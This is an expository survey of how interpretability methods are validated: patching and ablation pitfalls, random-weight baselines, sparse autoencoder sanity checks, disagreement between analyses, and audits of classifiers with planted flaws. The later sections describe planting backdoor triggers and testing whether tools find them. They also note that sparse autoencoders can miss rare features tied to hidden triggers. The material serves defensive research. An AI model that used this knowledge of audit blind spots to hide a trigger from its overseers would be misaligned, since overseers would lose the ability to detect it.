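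Setting a component to zero can also exaggerate a signal instead of removing it, as the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues shows. On their scale, +1 is a component's normal signal, 0 is the midpoint between its activations on a true and a matching false statement, and −1 is the opposite signal. Suppose the activations are 5 for true and 3 for false. The midpoint is 4, so zero is four times as far from it as either activation is. On the true statement, setting the component to zero is a dose of −4, an exaggerated "false" signal. On the false statement, it is a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal that the tester meant to remove.

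### Patching a single direction

Concepts often correspond to a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron or head, so researchers also patch directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a successful patch of this kind can be misleading. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

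$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, the second could affect the output but is zero for every input, and only the third carries the signal. Suppose we patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but this patch produces it by using variation in the disconnected first unit to make the second unit nonzero.

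In GPT-2 Small, a direction in one MLP layer was trained to control which name the model prefers. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 47%, but only by 13.5% after the part that can't reach the output was removed. Patching the entire layer slightly increased the logit difference. In contrast, a direction in the residual stream, the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs, still reversed the model's preference on average after the same removal.

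Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, pointed out that the removal test also rejects the third unit of the small network, which plainly carries the signal. Some combinations of the second and third units cancel at the output, so part of the third unit's direction counts as disconnected. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also found the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half the logit difference still matters, since several components usually contribute to one signal.

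The reply's objection to using the removal test as a general detector is sound, but the result for the entire layer doesn't depend on that test. Either the layer contributes nothing to this signal, or it makes two contributions that normally cancel out. Either way, a successful patch along one direction doesn't show that the layer normally passes the signal on.

### Benchmarks since 2025

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), addressed the inconsistency by fixing the tasks, the replacement prompts and the scoring, and by keeping some test data private. One track measures how far circuits of different sizes fall from a faithfulness of 1. The best method overall, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each connection, had an average gap between 0.00 and 0.22, depending on the model and task. Random circuits had gaps of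 0.68 to 0.75. Because the gap is averaged over circuit size, circuits with more than a tenth of the model's connections carry 90% of the weight, and a good score is little evidence of how faithful very small circuits are.

The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. On this model, the same method ranked a true connection above a false one 71% of the time, and the best method did so 81% of the time. Patching each connection separately, without approximation, did so only 28% of the time, although its gap on GPT-2 Small was just 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have used too few examples, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many connections together.

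A second track tests whether features stand for a concept. For example, a model may carry a one to compute 17 + 25, but 30 + 47 requires no carry. If some features encode the carry, moving their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Features from SAEs did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method trained on the concept itself did best. Makelov and colleagues used that same method to find their misleading direction. Because the benchmark's scores are based on successful patches, a high score doesn't rule out the same problem, though Makelov and colleagues consider it less likely in the residual stream, where most of these tests take place. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods and using nonlinear features improved results in a later competition on the benchmark.

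Better search helps only if the score ranks better circuits higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated methods on four language-model tasks. Under resample ablation, in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that was more faithful on one set of prompts reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. The average loss in these cases was only one or two percentage points, so many of the pairs were nearly tied. With zero ablation, these errors were more frequent, and the loss reached nearly 12 points for one method.

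Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacement values disturb the circuit's own components, and that they disturb some circuits more than others. They took 100 persistent errors and restored the normal values of selected signals outside both circuits. In 96 cases, restoring some choice of these signals reversed the wrong preference, and the reversal held on new prompts. This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the errors. However, they also used runs with resampled values to decide which circuit was better, so their standard doesn't show which circuit is closer to what the undisturbed model does. For now, the practical response is to report several ablations side by side, as the toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) does.

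### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about model internals into three levels, each needing stronger evidence than the last, and uses a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example.

| Level | Question | Typical evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
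| Correlation | Do these activations go with refusal? | A probe | Refusal can be predicted from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing them change refusal? | Ablation or patching over a set of prompts | This change alters the refusal rate under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, would a different activation have produced a refusal? | The same run with one change, and a statement of what stays fixed | This change would have produced a refusal in this run |

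Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the usual result of causal scrubbing are all averages over prompts. None of them justifies claiming to have found *the* mechanism, because another circuit might do equally well. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and judged that readers could interpret roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supports. They call these mismatches "potential gaps" because a verb like "encodes" may be only a convention.

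Some researchers consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further assumptions. A tester can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed, which has no equivalent for a patient in a medical trial, but it is hard to decide what else should be allowed to change. If the tester removes the name movers from GPT-2 Small, the model usually still prefers the right name when the compensating heads can respond, but its preference is much weaker when the tester freezes them. Both results are valid, so a claim about what the model would do without its name movers has to specify whether the compensating heads can respond.

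The IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 Small's average logit difference on sentences from 15 templates when activations outside the circuit are replaced with averages over prompts with three different names. This result certifies only the effect of that intervention on those inputs. It doesn't certify that the circuit is complete, because the score measures only sufficiency and would be just as high if a second circuit could do the same work. It also doesn't cover other inputs. Miller and colleagues found that the score depends on the order of the names even within the templates, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that an IOI circuit found on sentences with two people was less faithful on sentences with three. A verifier can prove agreement between a circuit and its model over a whole region of inputs, but so far only for networks much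 smaller than GPT-2 Small.

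## Random baselines and repeated analyses

Even if an experiment on a trained model is careful, the same method might produce an equally convincing result for a network that has learned nothing. Researchers can check this by running the method on a network with random weights. A second analyst might also study the same model and report something else, so researchers can repeat the analysis with different data, settings or random seeds to see whether the finding changes.

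### Saliency maps of random networks

A saliency map displays feature attributions as an image, highlighting the pixels with the highest scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for such maps. In the first, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a model on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the true labels. If the maps for a CT scan stay the same when the model is trained on shuffled diagnoses, they can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

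Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The bird in one photograph remained visible in the map after they randomised many layers, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values and so preserves some of the image's structure. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, lost all correlation with the original signs almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

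In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the results depend on the task. If an image contains a single digit on a blank background, both a trained and a random network might reasonably respond to the digit, so similar maps prove little about the method. They added a shape to each digit image and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the correct object for each model. Because both methods passed, Yona and Greenfeld suspected that the test is too weak to choose between them.

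A method can also pass a randomisation test for a bad reason. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that maps of pure noise get excellent scores because two noise maps don't resemble each other. It also pointed out that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers ignore the smooth surface of a lake, a faithful map should ignore it both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images to see which regions the output depended on, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of its ranking under randomisation.

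Neither group of critics disputes that an explanation has to depend on the model. If a method's maps don't change when the correct map should change, that is good evidence against using the method for that task. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the method is faithful.

### Dead salmon and probes

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested a very large number of regions without correcting for it, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI, where a full analysis of a random network still produces an explanation. The examples cover attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods. In one causal example, researchers matched the internal states of random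 networks to the steps of a proposed algorithm that the networks had never learned to carry out.

The paper demonstrates this with 300 film reviews and BERT, an older language model, with its weights randomized. Some directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success isn't a statistical accident. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still pick up words like "terrible".

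The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If $B$ random networks go through the same analysis and $k$ of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the network. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. In a third test, a probe estimated the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The random networks in this test kept the trained model's word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input), which alone explained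 about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones.

The probes are still accurate, and a developer who only wants to detect a topic can use information that was already in the words. The comparison with a random baseline matters when someone claims that the model *computes* a concept, and the choice of baseline then determines what counts as computing it. If the baseline has trained embeddings, only what the model's later layers add counts.

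### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model then described a sample of the features and used its descriptions to judge which marked words in new passages activated each feature. The scores for these judgments were often similar for trained and random models, particularly at the larger sizes. Scores were near chance in a control where each word had a new random embedding every time it appeared.

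As with the probes, a likely reason is that a random network preserves the identity of words. An SAE can then find a feature that responds to "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" accurately describes it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas features from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports very low similarity between the features of trained and randomised models. So SAEs find something different in trained models, but the usual score doesn't measure that difference. A high score certifies that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the feature reflects what the model learned.

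In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. Some versions fixed the directions that features stand for, and another fixed the patterns that activate them. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, these baselines nearly matched ordinary SAEs on the automated description score (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

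The baselines are less random than this suggests. In the version that came closest on reconstruction and editing, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction can meet that limit and still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with some new direction, while two random directions in a space as large as Gemma's typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With fixed directions, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and the variance the SAE could reconstruct fell from 85% to 58%.

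Korznikov and colleagues' test with known features is stronger evidence. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An auditor looking for a rarely active feature, such as one tied to a hidden trigger, could therefore miss it even with an SAE that reconstructs activations well. The artificial features were independent of one another, which real ones probably aren't.

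### Repeating the analysis

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in these weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to break down the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. If a search of one dictionary finds no feature for deception, a second dictionary might still contain one.

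In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit searches on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, resampling the prompts 100 times and varying their wording and the search settings. The resulting circuits were unstable under nearly all of these changes. Some of the instability arises before the search, because the effect of patching a single connection varies widely between prompts. Fast approximations of that effect add noise, and the cutoff for including a connection turns small differences in score into different circuits.

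Some of the variation between repeated analyses can be reduced by changing how connections are scored. EAP-IG, a widely used search method, changes the input gradually from one prompt to another and multiplies a connection's average slope by its total change in activation. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first half of this path, where the slope is 2, and stays constant in the second half, where the slope is 0. The connection contributes 2, but EAP-IG gives it a score of 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies the slope at each step by the change at that step and adds the results, which gives 2. Circuits found this way overlapped between samples of prompts at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

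Rewording the prompts can also change the circuit. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. If the model really uses different components for different templates, better estimation can't remove this difference. A certificate for "the agreement circuit" would then have to specify the templates it covers, and no list of templates could include every way of phrasing the task.

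### Many perfect explanations of one network

Analysts can disagree without any of them being wrong. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data when run alone. They then counted the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistently with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

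Starting from the algorithm gave no unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two different logical formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could stand for their intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the formula. Even with this demanding causal test, they found 159 matches, including some for each formula.

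The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

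These counts may overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because two circuits that differ by one connection count as two. The circuits also only had to be sufficient for the behaviour. Many would fail a test that also required the behaviour to disappear when the circuit is removed, although the 159 causal matches show that stricter tests don't guarantee a single answer.

The study shows that passing the usual tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation of a large language model is the only one that would pass, but it leaves open how many explanations such a model has. Language models learn many tasks with the same weights, which may leave less room for alternative explanations, but their size may leave more. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could disappear in larger models, and say that anyone who believes this has to show why.

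### One task, 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measured how much an analyst's choices could change a claim filed with a regulator. It considers two competent analysts who use the same software to study GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task, but with different defensible settings. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and took every setting from a published implementation.

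The plan varied seven choices: the objective for scoring connections, the ablation, the source of the replacement values, the metric for judging circuits, the cutoff for accepting one, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selected them. This gave 18,480 combinations. Every run with one of the seven scoring objectives crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cutoff. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

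A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might put in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. The statement named the layers where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there were nine possible claims. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses produce claim $c$, the share of pairs that disagree is

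$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The result was 73.2%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes filing a claim only if its most common version reaches a set share of the analyses, with 95%, 90% and 80% as possible thresholds. The claims fell far short of even 80%, and a much vaguer statement with only two possible versions reached 72.9%.

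Standardising a single choice didn't help much.

| What all analysts have in common | Pairs of claims that still differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Wording of prompts | 72.3% |
| Source of replacement values | 70.9% |
| Cutoff | 70.7% |
| Scoring objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size (a result of the analysis, not one of the seven choices) | 27.5% |

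The last row shows that much of the disagreement in the headline figure is about how large a circuit to report. A small circuit in the late layers could be the core of a larger one that lies mostly in the early layers, so the two most common claims may be compatible, although Mahale says they contradict each other. When the claim names only the layers and the circuits are equal in size, 27.1% of pairs still disagree about location. This average is lowered by the circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 connections, which all produced the same claim. Among circuits of up to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs at each size disagreed about layers or size class.

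Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones. Overall, the random circuits produced more consistent claims than the discovered ones, with 67.7% of pairs differing. This is an artefact of size, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and always yields the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones produced more consistent claims, with 27% of pairs differing, against 42% for the random ones. The discovered circuits therefore contain some information about the model, but not enough to pass the filing criterion.

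One possible defence, that the different circuits all do the same job, looks weak. The median pair shared only 4% of its connections, and two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, hardly more than chance would produce given their accuracy. However, a third of the claims came from circuits of just ten connections, and accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%. An analyst who first checked that a circuit could do the task would probably discard many of the smallest. Almost every circuit passed the comprehensiveness metric, while the other three metrics each rejected 63% to 78% of circuits, so just over half of the surviving claims rest on comprehensiveness alone.

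The 73.2% figure depends on this grid of settings and counts every combination that produced a claim equally. Real analysts tend to use default settings and might agree more often. The figure also depends on Mahale's own program for turning circuits into claims. Changing the boundaries between size classes gave figures from 70% to 77%, and leaving size out of the claim gave 57%. The study covers one model, one task and one software library. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it.

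### What the remedies can repair

Analysts can use a random baseline to rule out findings that don't depend on training. Several explanations of a trained model may all beat the baseline, so beating it doesn't show which one is correct. The baseline also has to match the claim. Completely random weights are a suitable comparison for the claim that a model learned something, but they are very easy to beat when the claim is that a particular layer computes what the model learned.

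Reporting uncertainty helps when the variation comes from limited data. Resampling the prompts shows how much a circuit depends on the sample, and using more prompts reduces that dependence. But an interval from resampling under one set of settings doesn't include the variation between settings. In Mahale's grid, using the same seed reduced disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, so uncertainty from sampling alone would have missed nearly all the disagreement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit equally well. Nobody can list that set for a large model, but several independent searches would give some idea of its variety.

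More varied interventions can shrink the set of candidate explanations. In the earlier example of a model that outputs A OR B, the circuits "A" and "B" are interchangeable, so preferring small circuits doesn't favor either one. But ablating either component alone doesn't change the output, so neither circuit is a complete explanation. Large models have far more components, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the remaining candidates.

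A fixed analysis plan prevents analysts from trying many settings and filing the most convenient result. If a regulator prescribed every setting, two analysts would agree almost automatically, but their answer could still be an artifact of those settings. Mahale's criterion avoids this by counting how many defensible analyses agree. But the company filing the claim chooses both the range of analyses and the claim's wording. A narrow range makes agreement easier, and a claim vague enough to fit every circuit would score 100%. A regulator would have to check that the range is wide and that the claim could have turned out false.

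How much non-uniqueness matters depends on the claim. Either circuit will correctly predict the output of the A OR B model every time. But it would be wrong to certify that disabling A removes the behaviour, no matter how stable the finding is across analysts or how clearly it beats a random network.

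## Classifiers with planted flaws

When analysts disagree about a trained model, they usually have no correct answer to check their explanations against. Researchers can create one by altering the training data so that a model learns a particular flaw. They confirm from the model's outputs that it learned the flaw, then see whether an explanation method reveals it. Running the same method on models without the flaw shows how often it reports a flaw that isn't there. The theorems about feature attribution prove that scores can mislead, and experiments with planted flaws can show how often they do, at least for the flaws tested.

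There are other ways to know what a correct explanation should show. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, used a model that rates beer reviews by first selecting some words and then predicting a rating from those words alone. They kept only reviews where deleting all the unselected words left the selection, and so the prediction, unchanged. SHAP still ranked an unselected word as the most important in 3% to 5% of reviews, depending on the aspect of the beer. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of an input, did so in up to 15%. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models whose outputs are sums of known terms. SHAP came closest to the true contributions, but all five methods they tested got worse as the number of features and interactions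 grew. These tests measure whether explanations are faithful to the model, not whether a person could use them to find a flaw.

### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished model and doesn't know that it recognises arthritis by a hospital tag on the X-ray. To test whether explanations would help such an engineer, they used three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a model could recognise the class by that feature.

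They then checked that each model had learned to rely on the mark. If $j$ is the marked class, the spurious score is

$$P(\text{model predicts } j \text{ with the mark added} \mid \text{it did not predict } j \text{ without it}).$$

A model counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three marks. These cutoffs exclude models that rely on a mark only some of the time, though real shortcuts may often work that way.

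Adebayo and colleagues compared feature attribution maps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for bone age. The three gradient methods are plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

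| Measure | Maps compared | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw (high is good) | Flawed model on a marked image, and an ideal map showing only the mark | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown flaw (high is bad) | Flawed and normal models on an unmarked image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
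| False alarm (high is bad) | Normal and flawed models on a marked image | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but not the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model relied on it. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps from normal models resembled the ideal "tag only" map slightly more (0.76) than maps from flawed models did (0.71).

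The measure for unknown flaws is harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the flawed model's maps differed from the normal model's. But the engineer has only one model and can't make this comparison, and a difference wouldn't identify the flaw. Two normal models might also differ this much, and the measure includes no baseline for checking that.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept methods and rankings of training images by their influence on a prediction. One concept method, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept for which the user supplies example images. It detected the tag and the stripe when the user tested for them, but not the blur, and the scores for other concepts did not reveal the flaws. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than attribution. Another method, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag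 in only 25% of examples. Ranking training images revealed the mark only if the user started from an image that contained it.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows median ratings.

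| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed model. Explanations without a warning did make people more cautious, lowering the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. But 3 is a neutral rating, and people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3.

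The explanations therefore helped with some visible flaws that people already suspected. Explanations are needed least for these flaws because, as in Bilodeau and colleagues' watermark example, anyone who suspects the tag can test for it by querying the model, which is how the researchers calculated the spurious score.

### Information that people cannot see

In a reply from the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked whether explanations contain information about a flaw even if people can't see it. For each of three marks (a square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models on simple pictures of shapes. They then used 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to judge from an explanation whether the explained model was flawed, and tested it on the remaining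 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

With the three-dimensional shapes, attribution maps revealed the flaw at least 98% of the time, even for unmarked images of unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing unusual. Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the earlier similarity measures. In an artificial example, a perfect map scored 1.000 on the measure for known flaws, but pure noise scored 0.965.

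The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Adebayo and colleagues studied what people notice when nobody has told them about the flaw. Cardozo and colleagues measured what a program can learn from the explanations of 140 labelled models, half of which have the flaw it will be tested on. A hospital would already have to know about its tag to train 70 models to rely on it. The program may also have detected traces of training on marked images other than reliance on the mark. The high scores show that the explanations contain the information, and a method that could extract it without labelled examples of the flaw would be valuable.

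### Recovering planted triggers

Attribution can only explain inputs someone already has. Feature synthesis instead constructs an image that pushes the model towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the image will resemble whatever triggers the flaw.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a classifier of everyday photographs. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the model label the image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which triggered the label "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of images, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

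The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a patch, and most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did. They then tested nine synthesis methods by showing their pictures to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single method, and no method worked for the styles. The average was highest when people saw pictures from all nine methods together, but the lead was not statistically significant.

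Even these results overstate how well the tools would do in a real audit. The researchers gave each method the class that the trigger produced, whereas an auditor would have to search all 1,000 classes. The right answer was also always among the options, so the test could not measure false alarms. Casper and colleagues add that models tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, which may make the triggers easier to find than real bugs.

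*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up in which one entry beat the earlier best of 49%, though style triggers remained difficult. Five entries also tried to name four secret triggers, all ordinary objects, without a list of options. Together they got 15 of 20 guesses right, and two entries named all four. Both compared the flawed classifier with a sound one, which the buyer of a suspicious model may not have.

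More recent tests cover other flaws and kinds of data. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent that proposes what an image model relies on and then revises its proposal. On a benchmark with 18 types of reliance, the agent did better than versions that did not revise. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a competition to find triggers in models that forecast time series.

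Researchers who plant a flaw in a classifier have to check that the classifier learned it. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained five sound classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four classifiers did significantly worse without the accompanying sound. The fifth, trained on dogs with ticking clocks, did not, so it had no shortcut to find. Without this check, a method that correctly found no shortcut in the fifth classifier would have been scored as missing one.

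Their method isolates the moments that most affect a classifier's output, has six audio models describe them, and keeps the descriptions that at least three models agree on. It clearly named three of the four shortcuts, but described wind only as "continuous sound". For models trained without the accompanying sounds, it never named those sounds. It did list "beep" and "explosion" for applause, and a reviewer would have to work out what these meant.

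### An audit by queries alone

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) counted both correct and false reports of flaws. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using data from a large clinical trial, and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as age 69. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, was not told which of the 32 models were flawed. It could only submit data for invented patients and read the predictions, and it audited each model three times.

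It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 models, and it found the flaw in 23 of them (95% interval 80% to 99%). The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. In a side test on two neural networks without planted flaws, access to the weights barely improved its description of the model.

A purpose-written program found all 24 flaws. Its programmers knew which three kinds to look for, but the auditor's prompt also listed them. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the auditor would find without being told what kinds of flaw to expect.

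The auditor also reported many problems besides the planted flaws. Of the 1,132 problems it reported, a program could check 1,089 against the models, and 60% of those failed the check. A report passed if the reported effect was present on average and changed the log-odds by at least 0.25, a factor of about 1.3 in the odds. Liu and Yang sorted the failures into types after seeing the results.

| Result of the check | Reports |
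|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Present, but too small | 412 |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Most of the failed reports were thus true but minor, and 15% of the checkable ones described something that the program could not find. A count of the planted flaws found would not show either kind of error, or how the auditor behaved on models without planted flaws. On those models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. Those runs listed 17 problems on average, compared with 10 for the flawed models.

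If a hospital treats any reported problem as a sign that a model is flawed, the false alarm rate is 21 in 24, or 88%. Even if the auditor flagged every flawed model, a flag would multiply the odds of a flaw by only $1/0.875 \approx 1.14$. If the hospital instead checks only the first problem on the list, a pass multiplies the odds by about 3.8, because the first problem passed the check in at least 68 of 72 runs on flawed models and in 6 of 24 runs on the others. This figure is rough because it rests on only eight models without planted flaws and on a rule chosen after the results were known.

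These eight models were not necessarily sound either. Some predict risk in steps because of how they are built, and the auditor often correctly reported these steps. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes a similar problem with hidden triggers. Models can develop "natural" triggers from ordinary data, for example by associating cows with grass. Flagging such a model counts as a false alarm only because nobody planted the flaw.

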